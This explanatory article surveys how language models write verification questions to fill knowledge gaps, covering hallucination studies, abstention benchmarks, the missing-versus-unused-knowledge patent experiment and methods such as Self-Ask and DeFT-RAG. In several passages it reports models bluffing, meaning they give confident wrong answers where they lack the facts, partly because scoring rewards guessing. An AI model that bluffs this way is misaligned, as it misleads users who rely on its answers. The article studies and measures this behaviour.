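# How language models ask verification questions to fill gaps in their knowledge before answering

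## Why models answer without the facts, and what asking first changes

A verification question is a factual question that a language model writes while it works, to find or check something its answer depends on. The answerer is whoever or whatever replies, which can be the model itself, a search engine, another model or a person. The technique addresses a familiar fault, which is that a language model asked for a date or a citation will usually produce one fluently whether or not it has the fact.

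A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts well. Any facts the model has from training are stored in those parameters, and it has no separate table of facts to consult. To answer a question, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, and repeats. After "The Forth Bridge opened in", the likely continuation is a year, so the model can give a year even if it didn't learn the right one in training.

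Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) emphasize falsehood in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasize lack of support in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, where the support must come from whatever the task treats as evidence. Under their definition, a true sentence can be a hallucination if the task was to report what a document contains and the document does not contain it.

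### Which facts a model is likely to lack

Models do not forget at random. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real and relevant. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works. On preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, it scored 0.43. For 16 of the models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted a formula:

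quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural dropout. For one with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. A model fifty times larger therefore does only a little better on the rare topic than the small one does on the popular topic. The fit accounts for 60% of the variation, and scholarly references are an unusual kind of fact, so these figures are a rule of thumb at best, though the direction is clear enough. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the rural dropout score to 0.90 by size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly thirty times as many as the largest model they tested.

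The weakest models still produce text in the form of a citation when they lack the facts to fill it. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references in political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and an author named Smith appeared in all 24 topics.

Models also have more trouble recalling facts they have stored when those facts are rare. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked models plain questions only about facts that the models could supply when given the surrounding Wikipedia passage. Gemini-3-Pro answered reliably for 84.6% of such facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 63.3% from the least-visited fifth.

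In theory, language models should have trouble with rare facts. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a model that saw the date only once in training has no pattern to infer it from, and 364 of the possible answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The bound applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further into assistants. Errors are still not inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong.

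For the rarest facts, Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval, which means fetching passages from a search engine or document store and placing them in the model's input. A program might search for the opening of the Forth Bridge and add the first encyclopaedia paragraph it finds to the input, above the user's question. The input then contains the year the bridge opened, so the model doesn't have to recall it.

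### Guessing and declining

A model without the fact can also abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its benchmark, a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. A model that replies "28.0" is wrong, while one that says it cannot be certain without checking a table has abstained.

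Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only help a model's score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to such tests end up training them to bluff. The AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds one half. The models get no tools or documents and are told to answer only when confident.

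Models still guess when they don't know the answer. When Artificial Analysis's benchmark appeared in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy, at 39%. Of the questions GPT-5 did not get right, it answered 81% wrongly and either abstained or came close on the rest. By September 2026 accuracy had risen, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. That model attempted 93.4% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 72.6% of those it did not get right. Greater knowledge leaves a model with fewer questions on which it might guess, but does not necessarily change how it handles them.

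Developers have some control over this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised question set from October, puts the same rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate proves little by itself, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Carbon is better evidence, because it had a rate of 11% and also the best net score on the leaderboard (54), ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (46), which had the highest accuracy.

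Precision and recall measure what a model gains and loses by declining to answer. Precision is the share of given answers that are right, and recall is the share of questions the model could answer correctly that it does answer correctly. Suppose a model could answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, attempts 70, and gets 63 right. Its precision is 63 out of 70, or 90%, and its recall is 63 out of 80, or 79%. Claude Fable 5.1's figures imply a precision of about 72%. Abstaining more often tends to raise precision but lower recall. Verification questions offer a way to avoid this tradeoff because the model can try to find the missing facts before guessing or declining.

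### Four steps and two bridges

Methods for asking verification questions before answering vary widely in the resources and components they need, but they share four steps. The model writes the questions, the model or the system around it chooses who or what will answer them, the answerer replies, and the model uses the replies in its final answer.

Take the question "How many years after the Brooklyn Bridge did the Forth Bridge open?" In the first step the model writes two questions: in what year did the Brooklyn Bridge in New York open, and in what year did the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge near Edinburgh, open? Both structures are famous, so in the second step the model might reasonably trust its own memory, though a search engine would be safer. In the third step the answers come back as 1883 and 1890. In the fourth the model subtracts and replies that the Forth Bridge opened seven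 years later. (A pedant could object that May 1883 to March 1890 is only six years and nine months. The question most naturally asks for the difference between the years.)

Now suppose the model answers immediately and gets the year for the Forth Bridge wrong, perhaps using 1889 because construction ended that December. It computes 1889 − 1883 = 6, which is correct subtraction from a wrong date. A reader who sees only "six years" can't tell whether the model had a wrong date or had both dates right and subtracted incorrectly. Yu and colleagues call the first error an unsupported premise and the second an invalid inference, and they point out that the accuracy of the final answer doesn't show which one to fix. Telling the model to be more careful with its arithmetic wouldn't correct a wrong date. Writing out the question about the Forth Bridge makes the date visible, so a person or a program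 can check it.

Asking first can still lead to a wrong answer, because each step can fail. If the model asks when workers finished the Forth Bridge, it may get the correct reply, "December 1889", and still answer six. A careless search may return the Forth Road Bridge, a separate crossing that opened in 1964, which would make the answer 81 years. If the model asks itself, it may repeat 1889 when the right year is missing knowledge, which it cannot produce even when asked directly. If the year is unused knowledge, the model can state it but did not apply it earlier. A model that receives the right year can also fail to use it.

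The model may ask its questions before it has written any answer, as it did above, or use them to check a draft before replying. With a draft, the model first writes "six years", then asks what that figure is based on. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model questions and corrects its own draft, works this way. A draft gives the model definite claims to test, whereas asking first requires it to foresee what the answer will need. The drawback of a draft is that the mistaken "six" is already in the text while the model checks it.

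The bridge question is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires combining two or more separately stated facts. Because it names both bridges, the model can ask for both dates at once. Other multi-hop questions have to be worked through in order. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The model has to learn that the first president was Sam Nujoma before it can ask who succeeded him (Hifikepunye Pohamba). The paper also explains that multi-hop questions are hard because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps fail independently, it completes k steps with probability at most pᵏ. At 90% per step, that is 81% for two steps, such as finding the two bridge dates, and 66% for four.

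### Where the method came from

The practice of asking follow-up questions also took shape in work on multi-hop questions. In *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, Malon and Bai (2020) built a system that sorts each paragraph it reads as irrelevant, containing the answer, or containing a useful intermediate fact. In the last case, a trained network writes a follow-up question, and a separate component that can handle only single-fact questions answers it. Malon and Bai mainly wanted to make each hop visible to people, and accuracy was a secondary aim. Allowing one follow-up raised the share of exactly right answers from 16.8% to 19.8% on 3,214 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset built on Wikipedia paragraphs. In one failure, the system was asked when the civil war in which the Bolsheviks defeated Alexander Kerensky had ended. The network asked for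 the name of the Russian civil war and got the answer "The Russian Civil War", which didn't help find the date.

The gain was modest partly because of the dataset. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) examined 100 HotpotQA questions in which one fact leads to the next, and judged that only 27 required both steps, or hops. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with it describes an animal, so a system can find the answer without using the reserve. A good follow-up question adds little in such cases. Trivedi and colleagues therefore built their dataset by joining pairs of single-hop questions in which the answer to one appears in the wording of the other. They discarded pairs if a trained model could still answer the second question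 when the first question's answer was masked. This produced about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with its sub-questions and their answers attached. By 2022, a prompt could replace the specially trained question-writer. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes the Self-Ask method, which prompts a model to write follow-up questions and either answer them itself or send them to a search engine.

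## What a knowledge gap is: missing facts and unused facts

A knowledge gap is a fact that a correct answer needs but the model is not using, either because it lacks the fact or because it has the fact and fails to apply it. Whether a follow-up question should go back to the model or to a search engine depends on whether the model has the fact.

### Four places a fact can be

Suppose a woman asks a model, "My great-grandparents took the train from Edinburgh to Dundee the day after their wedding. Did they cross the Forth Bridge?" The model answers yes, because trains between the two cities cross it today. This answer doesn't account for four relevant facts, each for a different reason.

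The bridge opened in March 1890. Most models can state the year when asked, so this one probably had the fact but didn't use it. Asking only when the bridge opened, without mentioning the great-grandparents, would test this. If the model gives the right year, the gap is unused knowledge, and the model can answer its own verification question.

Trains to Dundee may not all have switched to the bridge in its first weeks. A timetable for the month would show whether they did, and railway archives keep old timetables, but a model is unlikely to have learned one. A fact is on record but missing from the model if the model fails a direct question that a document can answer. A search engine can help if somebody has put the timetable online, and retrieval has its clearest advantage over asking the model again when the fact is rare, like this one.

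A woman may be the only person who knows the date of a wedding, from an inscription in a family Bible. A search engine would find nothing, or would find another couple with the same surname, so the model has to ask her. Much of what people want from a model depends on facts like this, such as which pills a patient took this morning or why an engineer left an odd line in a program.

Finally, the couple could have gone the long way round, through Stirling and Perth. If nobody wrote down the route and everyone who remembered it has died, no one can supply the fact. The model should then say what the dates make possible and abstain on the rest. This case is the hardest to test for, because a search can also find nothing when the record exists somewhere else.

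To the model, the timetable, the wedding date and the route are all missing knowledge, and the reply "yes, they did" doesn't show which of them caused the problem. Putting the question to the wrong answerer can make things worse, since a model that asks itself for the wedding date may well invent one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested models on questions that their reference material only partly covered. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, made an unsupported claim, meaning one absent from the material, on 161 of the 178 parts that the material did not cover, or 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 71%. Some of these claims may still have been true. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut the rates to 6% for Llama and zero for Claude, though Llama then withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. A prompt that tells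 a model to answer its own questions from memory can't include that sentence, because there is no material to stay within.

### When a direct question fails

A correct answer to a direct question shows that the model has the fact, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk) but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The model has the fact in some form, but only the first question retrieves it.

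To see how common unused facts are, researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded, meaning stored in the parameters, if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model also answered four plain questions about it, two in each direction, and got each right more than half the time. The models that encoded 95–98% of the facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro among them, could not recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning first. This standard is strict, since failing one of the four questions is enough to count against the model. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the encoded share is probably lower for facts from sources such as railway timetables. Still, a wrong answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the fact is absent, and rewording the question may bring it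 out. If no direct question does, the fact is missing for practical purposes, even if the parameters contain it, because the model can't answer its own verification questions about it.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) suggests why a model might be able to recall a fact in one task but not in another. It reports experiments in which removing a small set of parameters spoils the model's performance on a single fact in a single task but has little effect on the same fact in other tasks. So a model might give the Forth Bridge's date when asked for it, yet be unable to access it while working out a couple's route. On this account, a verification question elicits the fact through a task in which the model can produce it. The answer then becomes part of the input, where the model can read it while doing the original task.

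A conversation can also stop a model from using a fact it knows. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) first checked that a model could answer a factual question in two wordings, then argued for a false answer until the model accepted it. They then told it to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. With the whole argument still in its input, Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases. When the argument was replaced with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it was right in 42. The parameters were the same both times, so this is a very clear case of unused knowledge. The effect may be specific to that model, though, because the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the study showed no such difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

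### The patent experiment

These examples show that both kinds of gap exist, but not what share of the errors on a whole task each kind causes. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*. They took about 1.3 million computing and communications patents and about 178,000 biomedical ones, and matched patents with their closest counterparts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. A model then read both patents in a pair and decided whether they described the same invention. The correct answer was always no, because the US patent office had granted both patents, and its examiners check that each invention is new.

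The task is difficult. In one pair, both patents concern a transmission sent to many wireless devices at once, where a device reports back only if it fails to decode the message. One patent adds that the device receives the number of times the network will repeat the transmission, and the other that the devices share a set of channels for reporting failures. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all classified the two inventions as the same.

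For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. The model judged each pair three times, rating its confidence in each verdict from 0 to 10, and the verdict with the higher total confidence became its final answer. In the baseline condition, it saw only the two texts. In the other three conditions, it also saw six questions about each patent, which it had written when asked what background knowledge would help tell the two apart. Half of the questions were about simple definitions, and half were about things like the purpose of the invention or what it improved on.

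One condition supplied the questions without answers. Another added answers that the model wrote from memory. For the last condition, Wu and colleagues used Google Scholar to find ten relevant computer science papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. They cut the papers into overlapping pieces of 2,500 characters and gave the model the three pieces closest in meaning to each question. The model wrote the answers in both conditions that included them, but it had passages from the papers only in the last.

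At baseline, Llama 3.1 8B called about 70% of the pairs identical. Adding its own questions without answers lowered the error rate a little, and more questions didn't help further. Adding answers it wrote itself lowered the error rate considerably more, and the benefit grew as the number of questions per patent rose from one to six. Answers based on the papers worked best. But self-written answers improved on the baseline by more than paper-based answers improved on self-written ones, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the useful knowledge and was failing to use it.

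### From error rates to a share

A short formula makes the logic of the design explicit. Let e₀ be the error rate at baseline, e₁ the rate with self-written answers, and e₂ the rate with answers from an outside source. Then

unused share = (e₀ − e₁) / (e₀ − e₂)

The denominator is the repairable error, which is the error that goes away when the model gets the best available answers. The numerator is the part of that error that goes away when the model answers from memory. The remaining fraction, (e₁ − e₂) / (e₀ − e₂), is the missing share.

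Suppose the error rate is 70% at baseline, 50% with answers the model writes itself, and 42% with answers from an outside source. Unused facts then account for 20 of the 28 percentage points of improvement, or 71%, and missing facts account for the other 8, or 29%. In the real experiment, the model's own answers also reduced errors by more than the switch to outside answers did, so the unused share was more than half.

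This is a share of the repairable error only. In the invented example, the self-written answers remove 20 of every 70 mistakes, the outside source removes another 8, and 42 remain. Unused knowledge then accounts for 71% of the repairs but only 29% of the mistakes. Wu and colleagues write that most errors come from failing to use existing knowledge, but the design can support that claim only for the repairable errors. They acknowledge that some pairs may be impossible to distinguish using abstracts alone.

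The unused share also depends on how good the outside source is. If a worse search had left e₂ at 48% instead of 42%, the unused share would have risen from 71% to 20/22, or 91%, with no change in the model. This matters for the patents because research papers may not cover everything an engineer would want to know about them. Technical standards, product manuals and older patents might have served better, and a better source would have made the missing share look bigger. The opposite error can occur if the model has a fact but garbles it when answering its own question, because e₁ then goes up and the fact is counted as missing.

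### Simple questions from small models

Wu and colleagues also varied who wrote the questions. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters judged pairs with the help of questions from Llama models with 1, 8, 70 and 405 billion. The 3B model did best with questions from the 1B model, and the 8B model did best with those from the 1B model and from itself. Questions from the 70B and 405B models helped less. (The two largest models didn't take part as answerers because they already did well without help, and the 1B model didn't because it put its confidence at zero in 94.4% of its replies.)

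The most likely reason is that the small models asked simpler questions. The 1B model used "what is" or "what are" in 68% of its questions, compared with 44% for the 405B model, and its questions averaged 16.7 words, compared with 23.0. One sample question in the study asks for the primary function of a baffle board in a speaker system. A model with 3 billion parameters has some chance of answering that, but answering a long question that contrasts two mechanisms may require the very understanding the question was meant to provide.

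Wu and colleagues also found that answers to the small models' questions resembled the patent texts less, so the answers presumably included more outside information. These answers varied more when the answerer tried the same question ten times. They take this as a sign that the questions were more open-ended, but it could equally mean that the answerer was guessing. No large model acted as an answerer, so the result doesn't show that large models write poor questions for each other.

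### What else could lower the error rate

A more serious problem with the patent experiment is that the right answer is "different" for all 5,000 pairs. Any text that makes a model less likely to answer "same" will therefore reduce the error rate, whether or not it helps the model understand anything. Adding pairs in which the second text merely rewords the first, so that "same" is correct, could reveal this. To use invented numbers again, a model might answer "same" for 70% of the distinct pairs and 90% of the reworded ones, and then for 50% and 70% after reading some extra text. Its error rate on the distinct pairs would have fallen by 20 points, but the difference between the two kinds of pair would still be 20 points, so the model would be no better at telling them apart.

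Some of the baseline error in Wu and colleagues' main experiment may come from a habit of agreeing, which is neither a missing fact nor an unused one. The experiment asks only whether two patents are the same, and yes is always wrong. In a preliminary test that tried both wordings, Llama 3.1 8B correctly said yes at a high rate when asked whether the patents were different, but it also said yes for about 70% of pairs when asked whether they were the same. It must have said yes to both questions for many pairs. Mistral 7B also tended to say yes to either question, and Qwen 2.5 7B tended to say no.

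The most useful of the study's controls on this point replaces the paper-based answers with random excerpts of equal length from the same papers. These excerpts also lowered the error rate. With one, two or three questions per patent, the real answers had no statistically reliable advantage over the excerpts, but from four questions upward they did better. So the content of the answers seems to matter once there are enough of them, though part of the improvement comes from having any scientific text at all. In the invented example, if random text alone lowered the error rate from 70% to 60%, the improvement should be measured from 60%, and the unused share would drop from 71% to 10/18, or 56%. However, this control applies to the answers from papers, while the case for unused knowledge rests on the answers from memory.

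The appendix also includes pairs for which "same" is the correct answer. OpenAI's o3 model reworded 1,000 patents, and Llama 3.1 8B had to recognise each reworded version as the original invention. Unaided, Llama did poorly on both these and the distinct pairs, which is some evidence against the idea that it says "same" to everything. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it did substantially better on the reworded patents but hardly any differently on the distinct pairs. The appendix describes the reworded test for step-by-step reasoning, not for the model answering its own questions. If answering its own questions reduced its error on distinct pairs without lowering its accuracy on reworded patents, the objection would be much weaker.

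A comparison in an earlier version of the paper favours Wu and colleagues' reading. On the distinct pairs, telling Llama 3.1 8B to think step by step did not help, worked examples helped modestly, and six self-answered questions per patent helped most, so writing more text before deciding is not enough by itself. Even so, listing six answers under each patent might suggest to the model that the inventions are separate, whatever the answers contain.

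The strongest evidence on whether the facts were missing is when the papers behind the retrieved answers became public. About 81% were public by July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and about 86% by around October, when it released Llama 3.2, the family that includes the 3B model. Most of this material could therefore have been in the models' training data, which favours the view that the models had the facts but did not use them. However, a public paper may not have been in the training data, and a model does not retain everything it was trained on, especially on subjects with little coverage, as Smith and colleagues' test with scholarly references showed.

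Wu and colleagues also compared embeddings of the two sets of answers and found that they largely covered the same area. This shows that the answers were about the same subjects, but not that they agreed, since "the bridge opened in 1889" and "the bridge opened in 1890" would have nearly identical embeddings. The self-written answers also had an outlying cluster that Wu and colleagues suspect was hallucination. The paper-based answers were longer, averaging 62 words against 38, so their advantage might come from detail or length as much as from new facts.

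The questions are perhaps better evidence that little knowledge was missing. Many are as basic as asking what a digital-to-analog converter does, which an 8-billion-parameter model can very likely answer. But their simplicity also makes it less clear that the answers helped, because it is not obvious how knowing what a converter does would distinguish two patents that both use one. Unused knowledge probably explains some of the improvement, but how much will remain uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with pairs of both kinds.

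### A test where the right answer varies

Multiple-choice exams avoid the problem of the constant label. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026) asked small models each question five times, using questions from medicine, law and mathematics. They assume a model lacks a fact if it is wrong all five times, and that it has what it needs but chooses inconsistently between the options if it is sometimes right.

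In one medical question, a woman has ulcerative colitis, fever, low blood pressure and a rigid, swollen abdomen, and the models must choose the next step. The correct answer is a plain abdominal x-ray, but all the models chose a CT scan or a colonoscopy on every attempt. Answering correctly requires knowing that doctors confirm toxic megacolon, a dangerous widening of the colon, with a plain x-ray, and that colonoscopy is unsafe when they suspect it.

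The two kinds of error largely responded to different remedies, as they should if their causes differ. Alkiek and colleagues had the models think for longer, or answer three times and take the majority vote. Each remedy fixed under 7% of the always-wrong questions in every subject. Background knowledge written in advance by GPT-5 fixed 20% of them in medicine and about a tenth in law. The text also had to be relevant. Instructions picked at random from the same collection, which also contained procedures and warnings, lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points in medicine and law and by 0.7 in mathematics. Random excerpts had helped in the patent experiment, as expected if part of the gain there came from pushing the model toward a fixed answer, although those excerpts came from relevant papers.

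The share of always-wrong questions varied by subject, from about 6% in mathematics to between 21% and 32% in law, so outside facts can help more in law than in mathematics. However, five wrong answers to a question are only a rough sign of a missing fact, because the study's test can't distinguish a model that doesn't know a legal rule from one that knows it but misapplies it every time. The models still got most always-wrong questions wrong whatever they received, sometimes because the retrieved text didn't contain the deciding fact.

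These models had only a few billion parameters, and large ones seem to behave differently. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. The two studies measure different things, but their results are consistent if large models have stored many facts that they fail to recall, while small models more often haven't stored the facts at all. In that case, answering its own questions would help a large model more than a small one, at least with facts as well documented as those in Wikipedia.

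## What makes a verification question worth asking

A verification question is worth asking only if the reply could change the model's final answer, or lead to another question whose reply could. If a model needs the number of years between the openings of the Brooklyn and Forth bridges, asking who designed the Forth Bridge won't help, even if the answer is correct and easy to find.

### Queries, plans and clarifications

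A search query is text that a search engine matches against documents. "Forth Bridge opening ceremony" is a good query, but the model still has to find the date in the results. IRCoT, one of the methods that *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) compares with its own, is a borderline case. It sends each new sentence of the model's reasoning to the search engine. A sentence such as "the band is based in Toronto" isn't a question, but the passages that come back can confirm or contradict it. The sentence serves as a verification question if the model checks it against those passages, but it is only a query if the model adds them to its input and continues reasoning without checking.

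A step in a plan is an instruction, such as "subtract the earlier year from the later one". The model can carry it out well or badly, but no fact would answer it. A borderline case is a question with a blank, such as "In which city did [the performer] form a band?", written before the model knows who the performer is. Nobody can answer it until a name replaces the blank, so until then it is still a step in a plan.

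A clarifying question asks what the user wants, for example whether "the Forth bridge" means the railway bridge or the road bridge. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes this kind of ambiguity, where a request has several readings and the model could answer any of them, from underspecification, where a request may have only one reading but lacks a fact needed to answer it. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the question of how many she has left is clear, but no one can answer it without knowing how many she started with.

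A factual question that only the user can answer is a borderline case between verification and clarification. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, imagine a user who wants to clean up a chemical spill. The model should ask which chemical spilled, because water can make an alkali metal explode and paper towels can catch fire if they soak up an oxidizer. This is a verification question because it concerns the spill rather than the user's wishes, and the user may not know the answer or may get it wrong. Toles and colleagues suggest wording such questions so that users don't have to remember much, for instance by asking whether someone earned more than a certain amount instead of exactly how much.

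### Expected information gain

Information theory offers a measure of how much a question is worth before anyone has answered it:

expected information gain = H(Y) − E[H(Y|a)]

Y is what the model is trying to find out, and a is the reply. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p log₂ p over the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and four equally likely possibilities have 2 bits. E is the average over the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. The formula therefore gives the uncertainty before asking minus the uncertainty the model should expect to have after the reply.

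Suppose a model has narrowed the opening of the Forth Bridge to 1887, 1888, 1889 or 1890, and considers the four years equally likely. If it asks whether the bridge opened before 1889, either reply leaves two years, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question gains 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If it asks whether the bridge opened in 1890, it has a one-in-four chance of settling the matter. Otherwise three years remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The expected remainder is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so this question gains only 0.81. (Asking outright for the year would gain both bits, provided that the answerer knew it.)

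These figures assume that the answerer is always right. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give a formula for yes/no questions put to an answerer who gives the wrong reply with probability ε:

expected information gain = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and h(x) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. The first term is the uncertainty about the reply, and the second is the part of that uncertainty due only to the answerer's mistakes. For the even split with an error rate of 10%, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A reply of "yes, before 1889" no longer rules out the later years, so the model should give 1887 and 1888 a probability of 45% each, and 1889 and 1890 5% each.

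So an error rate of 10% removes nearly half the value of the best yes/no question. The even-split question gives 0.53 bits when put to this answerer, less than the 0.81 bits the lopsided question gives when put to someone who is never wrong. A model might therefore do better to find a more reliable answerer than to improve the wording of its question.

Grand and colleagues used the formula in a version of the game Battleship. One player, the captain, asks up to 15 yes/no questions about ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid and fires up to 40 shots, while a partner who can see the whole board answers. When Llama-4-Scout played captain, 18.5% of its questions had an expected gain of zero, usually because the answer already followed from the information it had. GPT-4o's rate was 14.6%. When each model instead wrote up to ten candidate questions and a program picked the one with the highest expected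 gain, the rates fell to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o.

However, better questions raised the two models' targeting scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.02 to 0.03. Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 only when the program also chose where to shoot and when to stop asking. The model had apparently made poor use of the replies when choosing its own shots.

Expected gain can also mislead because it is calculated from the model's own list of possibilities. If the model has wrongly excluded the true year, a question can have a high expected gain and still lead to a wrong answer. Expected gain also measures only the value of the next reply. Suppose a model must decide whether two film directors come from the same country, and each is equally likely to be French or Italian. Learning one director's nationality gains nothing, since the chance of a match is still one half,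 but learning the other's then gains a full bit. A model that always chose the question with the highest immediate gain would have no reason to ask either one. Multi-hop questions often work this way, because the early replies are useful mainly for what they allow the model to ask next.

### Asking in the right order

Like the question about Namibia's first president, some questions have to be worked through in order. Kang and Li give an example with two such chains, in which a model must decide which of two films, *Airheads* and *Return to Cabin by the Lake*, has the older director. Arrows here run from each fact to whatever depends on it:

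```
director of Airheads        →  date of birth  ↘

who is older  →  film
director of Return to Cabin →  date of birth  ↗
```

The model can begin with either film, or ask about both at once, because neither row depends on the other. Within a row, it has to find the name before it can ask for the date.

Methods that write all their questions in advance have to guess at this structure. Given a question about the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, one such method, LogicRAG, planned to look up the record label of the theme's composer, who was a different person. In another case, it searched for the city where "the performer" had started a band without first identifying the performer. Methods that leave blanks to fill in later can also fail if the model fills in the wrong name or none.

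DeFT-RAG avoids planning by having the model write one question at a time, with the original question and all the replies so far in its input. Each question should be self-contained, which means that it names everything it asks about and doesn't rely on the answer to another question. "Where does the North Sea meet the Atlantic?" qualifies, but "Where does that sea meet the Atlantic?" does not. The prompt contains these rules, in paraphrase:

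- Write one short question that finds the next missing piece of information.
- Choose a description that isn't built on another unresolved description. For the birthplace of the author of a book, ask for the author first.
- Replace descriptions with names as soon as the replies supply them.
- Don't ask for anything already known.
- Ask for facts that documents state directly, such as a date of birth rather than an age.

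If a question gets no answer, the model must reword it or work on another part of the problem. After each reply, a small, separately trained model checks whether the facts are sufficient. The process stops after six steps even if they are not.

In one successful run, the model had to find when a city elected its first black mayor, given only that the city is home to the company that makes Barton Premium Blend whiskey. The model asked who makes the whiskey (Sazerac), where Sazerac has its headquarters (New Orleans), and when New Orleans elected its first black mayor (the 1970s). Self-Ask, the earlier prompting method, skipped the first step and asked directly where the whiskey's maker has its headquarters. It got Bardstown, Kentucky, and did not correct the error.

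Kang and Li tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets, against 13 alternatives. With GPT-4o mini writing the questions and answers, it got 62.9% right on MuSiQue, compared with 57.7% for the next-best method, Hi-Q, and 41.2% for a single search on the original question. On HotpotQA it got 87.4%, compared with 84.0% for Hi-Q. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it got 85.2%, about the same as Self-Ask's 84.9%. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the question-writing rules, because the method also filters the passages it retrieves. Turning the filter off lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on a sample of MuSiQue questions and by 5.3 on HotpotQA.

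We can learn more about ordering from the failures. In the film example, the model broke its own rule and asked for the birth date of the director of *Return to Cabin by the Lake* before it knew who the director was. The search found nothing, so the model asked for the name and the date separately. It got both, but the system ran out of steps and answered directly instead, and the answer was wrong. Among questions of this type, 38% of the sub-questions that nested one lookup inside another got no answer, compared with 4% of those that asked for a single relation.

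A rule in the prompt can also lead the model to ask the wrong question. When one question required the date Barcelona signed Diego Maradona, the model correctly identified Maradona but then asked for his date of birth. Kang and Li suspect that the prompt's advice on comparing ages caused the error.

### Testing whether models ask the right question

Final accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model asks questions, because the model may guess the right answer without asking anything useful. Researchers have therefore built tasks in which they know exactly what information is missing.

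Li and colleagues removed one necessary value from each problem and had models choose which value to ask for from a list. The problems were school mathematics questions, block-stacking planning tasks, and logic puzzles about a person called Alice ("If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn"). The scores below are for models given no worked examples or instructions to reason step by step.

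| Model | Logic | Block planning | Mathematics in words | Mathematics in equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% | 96.7% |

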